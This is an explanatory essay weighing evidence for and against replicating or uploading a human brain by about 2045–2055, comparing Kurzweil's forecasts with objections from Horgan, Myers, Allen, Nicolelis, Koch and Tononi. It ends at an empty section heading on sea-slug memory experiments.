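# Can the human brain be replicated by mid-century? The evidence for and against

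## The forecast, the objection and the terms they use

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of nearly all of a brain, at a chosen level of detail, so that the model behaves as the brain does and through the same internal processes. In mind uploading, the most ambitious use of the idea, engineers would scan one person's brain and run the result on a computer, which would in theory preserve the person's memories and character. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Replication is a looser term for making a working copy of a brain in a computer by any method.

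The idea is central to forecasts of a technological Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. Singularitarians expect the Singularity within decades, and most expect human minds to merge with machines or to continue as copies inside them. The best known Singularitarian is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and entrepreneur, who predicts it will happen in 2045. Many neuroscientists find the timetable naive, and the science writer John Horgan argued their case in 2008.

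The two camps disagree more about whether the brain can be replicated by mid-century, meaning roughly 2045 to 2055, than about whether it can be replicated at all. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted a mostly sceptical issue to the Singularity. Yet its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, grants that consciousness comes from biological processes in the brain and that a machine could one day have it. Three of the contributors, Christof Koch, Giulio Tononi and Rodney Brooks, were confident that machines would become conscious but doubted that uploading would come in time for anyone then alive.

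### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that within two decades they would understand in detail how all the regions work. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029, a date that recurs throughout his writing, a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a human judge conversing with it and with a person could not tell which was which. He expected a finished account of the brain a few years before that.

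Kurzweil's forecast puts uploading later because it requires more computing and harder scanning. He estimated that matching the brain's abilities would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For uploading a particular brain he allowed 10¹⁹, a thousand times as much, since an upload has to preserve the details of individual neurons and their connections. He expected nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from the inside. In *The Singularity is Far*, David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who doubts the timetable, gives Kurzweil's date for routine uploading as the late 2030s. Kurzweil himself called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection.

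The Singularity is a separate event, and Kurzweil dated it by a different method. In the questions and answers on his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he set it at 2045, the year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the argument and concluded that the date rests largely on trends in computer hardware and a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Brain science plays little part in the argument. When asked whether engineers will simply copy a human brain into a supercomputer, Kurzweil answers that he expects a full understanding of the brain's methods, which AI designers can then add to their tools.

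In 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In a Science Friday interview that June, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he kept both 2029 and 2045, and described 2045 as the point when people will think partly in their own brains and partly in the cloud, through a wireless link. The book's date is slightly less exact, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, with the Singularity arriving some time in the 2040s.

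Kurzweil's date for uploading has slipped by a few years, while his headline year has not changed. Rich (2024), in a *New York Times* review of the book, gives the upload date as the early 2040s. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a longevity site's list of passages from the book, includes one in which nanobots enter a living person's brain in the early 2040s and copy all the data that form memory and personality. In another, Kurzweil expects computers to simulate human brains in all the ways people might care about within two decades or so, or around the mid-2040s. Some of his admirers do not distinguish the upload date from the headline year. Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near* describes how the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov and others made 2045 a target for uploading minds.

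### Horgan's objection

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, his essay for the IEEE Spectrum issue, Horgan (2008) observed that singularitarians tend to be computer specialists, and that brain specialists often find their scenarios laughable. His main source was Eric Kandel of Columbia University, who won a Nobel Prize for work on memory. Kandel said that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind, and that the best available answers were informed opinions. Gerald Edelman, another Nobel laureate, said that every brain is unique and constantly changing, so the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice.

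Directly after Kandel's remark, Horgan wrote that neuroscientists “lack an overarching, unifying theory to make sense of their sprawling and disjointed ...”. His example was Kandel's own prizewinning discovery of the “chemical and genetic processes that underpin memory formation in sea slugs”. When Horgan revised the essay eight years later as Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he dropped the mention of the prize and put a dash before the last three words, which turns the slugs into something of a punch line. In both versions he claims that neuroscience has many good results, including the slug work, but no theory that joins them up.

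People often add a stronger claim to this one, that research on slugs cannot support a forecast of replicating a whole human brain. Horgan did not write that, but Steve Mirsky, a podcast host, said something closer to it when he spoke to Horgan in Scientific American's *One Singular Sensation* (2008). Mirsky noted that Kandel had worked out the most basic workings of memory in an invertebrate, while Kurzweil expected people to understand the human brain well enough to replicate it within Kurzweil's lifetime. Horgan agreed but returned to his own point that Kandel had explained one small part of the puzzle, other researchers had explained other parts, and nobody had any idea how it all fits together.

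The two claims need different evidence. Horgan's is about the state of neuroscience, and one can check it by looking at what neuroscientists can explain. The stronger claim is about an inference from slug memory to a forecast, and Kurzweil does not rely on that inference. He bases his dates on trends in computing and scanning and on existing models of particular brain regions, so criticism of the slug research does not weaken those grounds. Horgan's claim does bear on them, but only if copying a brain requires a theory of how it works. He makes that assumption fairly explicit in the revised essay, where he argues that the obstacle to uploading is the neural code, the still unknown rules by which activity in nerve cells represents perceptions, memories and intentions.

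### Neurons, synapses and the size of the brain

Nerve cells, or neurons, carry the brain's signals. Each one gathers input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends a signal down an output fibre, the axon. This signal, called a spike or action potential, is an electrical pulse of about a tenth of a volt. It lasts about a thousandth of a second and does not fade, even along an axon a metre long. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the first cell influences the second, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses form, strengthen, weaken and disappear all the time. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It shows which cells can influence which, but does not record the spikes.

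Brains differ enormously in size. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of a survey of the field, give approximate figures for the five animals that the survey covers:

| Animal | Neurons | Volume (cubic millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), adult | 300 | 0.002 |
| Zebrafish larva, 5 to 7 days old | 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | 0.04 |
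| Mouse, adult | 70 million | 420 to 460 |
| Human, adult | 86 billion | 1 to 1.5 million |

By these numbers, a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly brain. The survey does not give a definite human synapse count. A common estimate, which Kurzweil also uses, is on the order of 100 trillion, or a little over a thousand synapses per neuron.

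Horgan gives higher figures of 100 billion neurons and quadrillions of connections. He gets the second figure by multiplying the number of neurons by 100,000, treating the maximum number of links a neuron can have as if it were typical. But when he explains the singularitarians' estimate of the brain's computing power, he uses one quadrillion synapses, each handling ten spikes a second. That gives 10¹⁶ operations per second, the same total as Kurzweil's. Even a tenfold error in the synapse count would move Kurzweil's dates by little more than three years if, as he supposes, computing power for a given price doubles every year.

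A bigger uncertainty is whether counting spikes is the right way to measure what a brain does. The British neurobiologist Steven Rose, whom Horgan cites in the *Scientific American* version, suspects that brains also process information through genes, hormones and other processes at scales above and below the single neuron. If Rose is right, the computing power required could be many orders of magnitude larger. At one doubling a year, each extra factor of a thousand would add about ten years. A scan of neurons and synapses would also miss part of what makes the brain work, and faster computers would not fix that.

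### Simulation and emulation

People use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but narrower definitions help in judging claims to have copied a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the outputs of the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its internal causes may differ. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the original system's internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail.

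Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, and it answers questions close to the diary's contents well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory, in whatever physical form the brain had stored it, or report that there was none. More training on the diary would not give the model this ability, because a diary contains far too little information to determine which of many possible brain states produced it.

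This distinction is a problem for Kurzweil's proposed way of confirming that an upload has worked, a personal Turing test in which a judge must be unable to tell the copy from the original person. The test examines outputs, so a good enough simulation could pass it, at least with a judge who did not know what to ask. But Kurzweil describes building something much closer to an emulation, from a scan of individual neurons and connections. To verify an emulation, somebody would have to compare what happens inside the copy with what happened inside the brain.

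Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a minimum standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation. According to their website's summary, the model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, a diversity of cell types and an accurate connectome at the level of synapses. Each cell must be at least a point neuron, a simplified model cell with no shape that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and the whole model must run on the timescale of spikes. The summary does not list learning as a requirement, nor neuromodulators, the chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter the responses of many neurons. A model could apparently meet the standard and still be unable to form a new memory. Zanichelli and colleagues state explicitly that meeting the standard only makes a model a candidate and does not show that it is accurate.

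A model can count as "whole brain" without including every neuron. The full text sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons in the target brain, and the website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. For a human brain, the first threshold would let modellers leave out up to 8.6 billion neurons and the second up to 4.3 billion. The volume condition also limits how large a region they could omit entirely.

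### Three goals in one debate

Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and his critics comes from treating three projects as one: explaining the mind, copying a generic human brain and copying a specific person.

Explaining the mind means saying how activity in neurons produces perception, memory, decision and consciousness. Kandel's remark and the theory that Horgan finds missing are both about this. In the podcast, Horgan was willing to set consciousness aside, and said that recognising a can of Coke, or remembering what one did that morning, was also profoundly mysterious.

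A copy of a generic human brain would behave like a human being without being anyone in particular. Its makers could pool data from many brains and fill any gaps with typical values, as long as the result worked.

Typical values are no use for copying one person, whose memories lie in the details that differ from one brain to the next. Edelman's point about uniqueness matters most here, as does a thought experiment of Rose's that Horgan's later essay retells. Rose imagines a “cerebroscope” that records everything in his brain, at every scale, as he watches a red bus come down the street. He argues that it still could not reconstruct what he feels, because his response depends on his whole history, including a childhood incident in which a bus almost ran him over. Horgan concludes that no one could extract a mind and move it to another medium. That conclusion goes further than the thought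 experiment, which shows how hard it would be for an outsider to interpret a brain's activity. A copy that preserved the physical traces of the childhood incident might react to buses as Rose does, even if no one could interpret those traces.

Kurzweil has dates for all three projects. He expected people to understand how every region of the brain works by the mid-2020s. That forecast belongs to explaining the mind, although he meant principles that engineers could use, not a solution to the problem of consciousness. In 2024 he forecast that computers would simulate human brains around the mid-2040s, which best fits the generic copy. He first predicted uploading, which means copying one person, for the late 2030s and now predicts it for the early 2040s. The Singularity, which he dates to 2045, is not part of any of the three projects, because machines could pass human intelligence without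 anyone having copied a brain.

Horgan sets no date. His evidence concerns explaining the mind, and he uses it to reject the copying of individual people, hardly considering a generic copy. Linden believes that researchers will eventually solve the fundamental mysteries of the brain, but that useful mind uploading by the 2020s or even the 2030s seems overly optimistic. He does not say whether 2050 is realistic.

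## Whether copying a brain requires a theory of how it works

Sceptics argue that neuroscientists have no unified theory of how brains make minds, and that nobody can replicate a brain without one. If both claims are true, replication by mid-century is unlikely, because neuroscientists would have to develop the theory early enough for engineers to use it. But the two claims need separate evidence, because engineers might not need a theory even if neuroscientists lack one.

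### Candidates for the neural code

In Scientific American, Horgan treats the neural code as central to the missing theory. The oldest of the main candidates is the rate code. In the 1930s the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian recorded from single sensory neurons in frogs and eels and found that a stronger stimulus made them fire faster, up to about 200 spikes a second. Later experiments seemed to show that all animals' neurons signal this way. In a pure rate code, only the number of spikes in a given period carries meaning, while in a temporal code their timing matters too. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a gap, the sequences 010101 and 100011 are the same message in a rate code, since each has three spikes, but they may be different messages in a temporal code.

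Spike timing can add a lot of information. Across ten time slots that each hold one spike or none, the number of spikes has 11 possible values, from zero to ten, so it conveys at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5. The exact pattern has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible values, so it conveys at most 10 bits. A neuron would reach these limits only if it used every value equally often, which real neurons do not do. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps with decisions, fire on average only once or twice a second. If a neuron fires at random twice a second and each slot lasts a hundredth of a second, the limits fall to about 0.8 bits for the count and 1.4 bits for the pattern.

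Other candidates involve many neurons at once. In Edelman's version of a population code, which he called neural Darwinism, large groups of neurons stand for different memories and compete to match what the animal is seeing, so the brain quickly settles on "dog" or "cat". The idea never caught on, which Horgan partly blames on Edelman's jargon. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that neurons firing in step about 40 times a second play a key role in consciousness.

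Koch later helped to revive a nearly opposite idea, that single cells can be highly selective. He and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried studied people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons, and found neurons that responded to pictures of one particular person, such as Bill Clinton or Sylvester Stallone. Many other neurons must also respond to Clinton, because the electrodes reached only a tiny sample of the patients' neurons and the chance of hitting the only such cell among billions would be negligible.

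Koch doubts that one code will cover everything. The sounds in a word change within a fraction of a second while smells come and go slowly, he says, so hearing and smell probably need different codes, and codes also seem to differ between species. If Koch is right, the single code Horgan is asking for does not exist, and its absence is a fact about brains more than a failure of neuroscience. Researchers would still have to work out the many local codes, and they are a long way from doing so. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), Pieter Goltstein of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence says that neuroscientists can see spike rates in visual neurons but do not know what the spikes are for. Arjun Bharioke, who works on neural circuits in Basel, says there are not even general rules for guessing what a given circuit will do.

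The unsolved neural code matters to someone building a copy mainly because it determines how precise the copy must be. A copy that reproduced every spike at the right moment would preserve whatever code the brain uses, so its builders would not need to know which one it was. No real copy will be that exact. If its spikes arrived a few thousandths of a second early or late, it would preserve a rate code but might scramble a temporal one. Until researchers know which code a region uses, they cannot say how much error it can tolerate.

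### Neuroscience methods applied to a microchip

Many neuroscientists hope that enough data will lead to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on a device that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and traced 3,510 transistors and all their connections, which gave the equivalent of a connectome. A simulation tracked every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Because the chip is virtually identical to the one in an early Atari games console, Jonas and Kording could simulate it starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the three games as behaviours and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

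They began by disabling transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were needed by some games but not others. Even a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed was not specialized for that game. It carried out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that Donkey Kong happened to need at start-up and the other games did not.

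Other standard methods misled them in similar ways. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and found transistors whose firing depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The ones they picked out as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also applied a statistical test that brain researchers often use to infer which regions influence which others, and it found some real links and missed others. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Knowing about those signals does little to explain how the chip processes information.

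Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain with these methods. They acknowledged that brains and chips differ greatly, that the three games were crude probes, and that they watched the chip only as it started up. They also used textbook techniques, and newer ones may do better. Still, the chip should have been easier to understand, since it has no randomness and only one type of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. *Neuroscience needs behavior* calls the result sobering and uses it to ask whether examining the hardware can reveal the processes behind behaviour.

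### Theories that try to unify the field

A unifying theory would have to connect findings as far apart as Adrian's spike counts and Kandel's chemistry of memory. The best known attempt is the free energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Friston starts from the observation that a living thing must keep itself within a narrow range of states, and so must avoid surprise, meaning sensory input that its internal model of the world rates as improbable. A brain cannot calculate surprise directly. According to Friston it reduces a related quantity, free energy, which can be written as

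F = −ln p(o) + D

where p(o) is the probability that the model gives to the observation o, −ln p(o) is the surprise, and D measures how far the brain's present beliefs are from the best ones it could hold given that observation. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and pushing it down keeps surprise in check. The brain can do this by revising its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action.

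The main objection to the free-energy principle is that it is too general to test, because almost any behaviour can count as reducing free energy under some model. Friston largely accepts this, and says that experiments can test only the models of brain circuits that researchers derive from the principle. Those models would interest someone building a copy, but they could not work out what any given neuron does from the principle alone.

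Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, makes more specific claims in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. He divides the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the human brain, into about 150,000 similar columns. In his theory, each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where on the object its input comes from, as if on a map, and the columns then vote on what the object is. The main objection is that the evidence for such maps comes mostly from an older region involved in navigation, and there is little evidence that ordinary columns across the neocortex have them. The theory also explains much less about the rest of the brain. Neither Friston's theory nor Hawkins's is generally accepted, so Horgan's complaint that the field lacks a unifying theory still holds.

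Supporters of rival theories of consciousness have gone further than those in other areas towards settling their dispute by experiment. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a single whole, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex plays a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and the criteria for passing, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

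The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The neutral teams scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
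|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold what a person sees? | The back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects; the prefrontal cortex held little or nothing about which way a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it goes | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal response when the image appeared but almost never when it went |
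| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory; a second, exploratory measure found brief links that fit workspace theory better |

Workspace theory did worst at predicting the brain's response when an image disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted pattern of one response when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. The method could detect this pattern, because ten electrodes in visual areas showed it. Integrated information theory required lasting synchrony in early visual areas, which the study did not find, but this was a weaker test because only 12 electrodes lay in those areas. Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and left readers to weigh the evidence.

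The tests addressed where each theory places consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical core, so supporters can change the location and keep the rest. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, argues that the study's more important lesson is about measurements of consciousness, since other theories share some of the failed predictions. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further round of tests in monkeys and mice, which can supply the recordings from individual neurons that the human study lacked. For now, Horgan's premise that we lack a theory of how the brain works looks sound, most of all for consciousness.

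### Copying without understanding

The premise that copying a brain requires a theory of how it works is much weaker. Sandberg and Bostrom reject it in their 2008 roadmap, assuming that the builders of an emulation must understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the whole. The builders would need a database of the relevant parts, with the state and connections of each, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. A computer would apply the rules to every part, move the clock forward by a fraction of a millisecond, and repeat. If the data and the rules were right, the copy would remember and recognise things because the original did, even if nobody could explain how. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, a reply to a critic of Kurzweil, Cannon (2011) also argues that scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand.

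In the microprocessor study, for example, a copy made from the chip's wiring diagram ran the games even though Jonas and Kording's methods did not show how the chip worked. They acknowledge that the diagram made a perfect simulation possible and that they could not have done the study without it. The study therefore supports Horgan's view that neuroscientists are far from understanding the brain, but it weakens the claim that they must understand the brain before they can copy it. Bharioke also separates copying from understanding. He says that making a replica of the brain would not satisfy him that he understood it, because understanding means being able to predict what a circuit will do.

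But whoever simulated the chip knew in advance what a transistor does. All the transistors were of one type, and each always gave the same output for the same input. Nobody has an equivalent rule for each of the brain's many kinds of neuron and synapse, and nobody has settled which parts need rules. Someone can copy a letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, but only if they can tell the ink from the dirt. In a brain, the features that must be copied might be just spikes and synapses, or they might also include the shapes of dendrites, the mix of proteins at each synapse and the surrounding hormones.

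Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that a model of the brain can leave out everything finer than some level of detail, coarser than atoms, and still behave correctly. They do not claim to know which level that is, and finding it is largely a problem of measurement.

How well scientists understand even a single neuron depends on what they want to know. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that they might feel reasonably satisfied at this level, thanks to equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for how a spike arises and travels, and that identifying the brain's larger modules is harder. That would favor the kind of emulation Sandberg and Bostrom describe, which requires understanding the neurons but not the modules. But Megha Sehgal of the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that researchers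 barely understand how one neuron computes, including what happens in the branches of its dendrites. An emulation would need to account for both the spike, which Hodgkin and Huxley explained, and what determines when a neuron sends one, which is what Sehgal is talking about.

The first attempts at a copy will almost certainly fail, and the builders will have to work out why. With the chip, anybody could see whether Space Invaders appeared on the screen. A faulty brain model with billions of neurons might produce seizures, no activity or noise, and any of millions of uncertain values could be the cause. Builders who knew what a healthy circuit should do could look for the fault region by region. Without that knowledge, they would have to rely on very good measurements of the parts. So a copy may not need a theory of the mind, but it needs detailed knowledge of the components, and some knowledge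 of circuits would probably save years.

Kurzweil does not fully adopt Sandberg and Bostrom's position. He expects researchers to understand the brain's methods first, and in a 2011 reply to the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen he denied proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without that understanding. His forecast that researchers will understand every brain region by the mid-2020s therefore depends on the kind of knowledge that Horgan says is missing.

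### How much there is to understand

If builders need to know the components and some of the circuits, the date depends on how much there is to learn and how fast researchers can learn it. Kurzweil has argued that there is less to learn than people think, because the design of the brain has to fit in the genome. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the total is 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he estimates that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain and equates those 25 million bytes with a million lines of computer code.

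The biologist PZ Myers, of the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked this estimate in a 2010 blog post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. His main objection was that the genome contains no design for the brain, only instructions for making proteins and for switching genes on and off. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids, which by his reckoning would take only about 12 bytes of Kurzweil's code. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to run experiments on how it interacts with several other proteins.

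Some of Myers's evidence is out of date. He listed predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence as an unsolved first step, and since 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold has done this well for most proteins. But a protein's shape doesn't fully explain what it does in a living cell. Myers also overstated his case when he said that nobody could simulate a brain without knowing exactly how RHEB works. That would be true of a simulation that grew a brain from its genes, but someone who scanned an adult brain and modelled its neurons might need to know only how RHEB affects the neurons' behaviour.

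Kurzweil replied that he had expected reverse engineering to take two decades, not the one reported in the press, and that he had never proposed to do it by reading the genome. He argued instead that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment, however complicated the route from genome to brain. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with one module of four cell types recurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

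Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the information in the genome does not limit the complexity of the brain that grows from it, because other processes keep adding information. Similarly, he argued, a perfect emulation of an Intel processor would not include the video game Halo. He accepted that the cortex is repetitive, but said that each of its cells also has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify. SkepticBlog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* sided mostly with Myers, and objected that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. For example, the visual cortex needs light to develop properly, and the language areas need speech.

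Kurzweil's genome estimate does little to support his dates. He is right that a short set of instructions, run without outside input, cannot produce a result that takes more information to describe than the instructions and the rules for running them. But short instructions can be very hard to decipher, and they do not contain the information that the outside world adds. Copying a particular person would take far more information than Kurzweil estimates for the brain's design. Identifying the target of one synapse among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so an uncompressed list of targets for 100 trillion synapses would fill about 450 trillion bytes, some 18 million times his figure. Regular patterns would shorten the list, but a person's memories lie in the irregularities. The genome estimate is most relevant to a generic brain, and only if engineers could simulate how it develops.

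In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more general argument, which they called the complexity brake, against Kurzweil's schedule in *MIT Technology Review*. In an extract in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complex. They said evolution has shaped every circuit in the brain for its own task, so understanding the brain gets harder as people learn more about it. In further extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they argued that scientific breakthroughs come irregularly rather than on a smooth, accelerating curve.

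They applied this to copying as well. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from its full anatomy without knowing how the parts work together. They are asking for knowledge of parts and interactions, as Sandberg and Bostrom do, so the two sides are closer here than they seem, though they disagree about how long it will take to get that knowledge.

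Koch estimated that working through the interactions of the 2 million neurons he took for the visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even with computers improving at the rate of Moore's Law, according to Scientific American's *Modular complexity and reverse engineering the brain*. He began with the number of ways to divide a set of components into interacting groups, which is 5 for three components, 115,975 for ten, and unimaginably large for 2 million. He added that if the brain consists of modules, as electronic circuits do, researchers can study each one and then the links between them. According to the article, the brain is plausibly modular, but nobody is sure how to define the modules. Koch's 10 million years is best read as the time needed to study every combination, whereas a copy of a brain has to include only the interactions that actually occur in it.

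Kurzweil again appealed to the genome in his reply to Allen and Greaves. If every circuit in the brain had its own design, he said, the full design would require hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. This is a fair objection to their claim that evolution refined every circuit individually. But experience can make circuits differ in ways the genome doesn't specify, and Allen and Greaves had mentioned environmental influences too. Kurzweil also said that scientists struggling with the next step tend to underestimate how far later tools will take them.

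SkepticBlog gave speech recognition as an example of a technology in which each small gain in accuracy took more work than the last. That was a reasonable example at the time, but neural networks have since made speech recognition accurate enough for everyday use. Later progress has also weakened Allen and Greaves's claim that nobody could write the software for a Singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. AI has advanced enormously since 2011, although its developers did not begin with such an understanding and cannot explain in detail how their largest models work. This is a good reason to doubt that machine intelligence requires a theory of the mind, but it gives little reason to doubt that copying a brain does, because copying means matching an existing system whose parts are hard to observe.

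AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies the main gap in Allen's argument, which is that he gives no measure of how far brain science has to go or how fast it is moving. Without those figures, saying that progress is slow and the goal is distant does not rule out reaching it by 2045. Myers made the same complaint about Kurzweil, who had given no starting value for his exponential growth. The genome estimate and the complexity brake are both arguments about dates, but neither includes the figures needed to calculate one.

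### Objections that would apply at any date

Rose and Nicolelis raise doubts about replication that more time would not remove, as do Koch and Tononi about consciousness. If any of them is right, some form of replication is impossible in principle, or at least on ordinary computers.

Rose's thought experiment about the cerebroscope and the red bus is about reading minds. He adds that interpreting the recording would take his "entire neural and hormonal life history" and knowledge of the social setting, since he would feel differently about buses if terrorists had recently attacked one. A copy that kept the traces of his past would need none of this, and it would learn of an attack through its senses, as Rose would. His argument is a serious obstacle to reading memories from a scan. For copying, it mostly raises the level of detail required, since the scan would have to capture every trace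 that matters, including chemical ones.

Horgan goes further and concludes that the Singularity is a religious vision and a pseudoscientific fantasy. Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, replies that wanting something to be true does not make it false, and that Horgan himself treats the neural code as a scientific problem whose solution might make uploading possible. Messerly accepts that extracting an individual mind would be extremely difficult, but an idea can be difficult to carry out without being pseudoscience.

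Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist known for connecting brains to machines, said that the brain is not computable and that no engineering could reproduce it, according to a 2013 article in *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that its most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells, and he compared it to the stock market, which is also unpredictable.

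But a system can be unpredictable and still be computable. Weather is nonlinear, and no one can forecast a particular afternoon months ahead, yet computers simulate realistic weather every day. A copied brain would similarly drift away from its original, and so would a second biological brain that started out identical, because neurons are noisy. To show that the brain is strictly uncomputable, Nicolelis would need to find a process in it that affects what the person thinks or does and that no program could approximate closely enough.

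In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel suggest that the brain's electromagnetic fields play this role, as an analogue process that a digital machine cannot capture. But computers routinely model electromagnetic fields, and the brain's own noise limits how precise such a model would have to be. If the fields matter, an emulation would have to include them, which would take more time and computing power but would not make the project impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom list computability among their assumptions, so they would have to give up their plan if Nicolelis were right.

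Koch and Tononi accept that engineers might copy a brain's behaviour but doubt that the copy would feel anything. *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008) uses a camera to explain integrated information. A one-megapixel sensor whose pixels can each be on or off has 2 to the power of a million possible states, but the pixels do not affect one another, and a million independent light detectors are no more conscious than one. A conscious brain also has a vast range of states, but its parts affect each other so strongly that nobody could divide it without changing what it does. The theory's measure of this integration, Φ (phi), is meant to give the level of consciousness.

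Seven years later, in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Koch and Tononi explained what the theory implies for copies. Φ depends on how a machine's physical parts act on each other, not on the program it runs. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others at a time, so the hardware has very little integrated information even while it simulates a brain that has a great deal. A perfect digital copy of a person would therefore talk and act like the original but experience next to nothing. Hardware with physical connections laid out like a brain's could experience more.

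This conclusion depends on the theory being right, and the theory has other consequences that many people find hard to believe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a simple grid of logic gates, if large enough, would have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing of interest. Tononi accepted the result and held that such a grid would be conscious. Someone who thinks instead that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of, would expect a faithful emulation to be conscious.

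Behaviour could not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the copy to insist that it has feelings. A copy without experience would still meet the definition of whole brain emulation and be just as useful for studying disease. Nobody outside the machine could tell that experience was missing, but the copy would be a failure for someone hoping to survive by uploading.

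## Memory experiments in sea slugs and other animals

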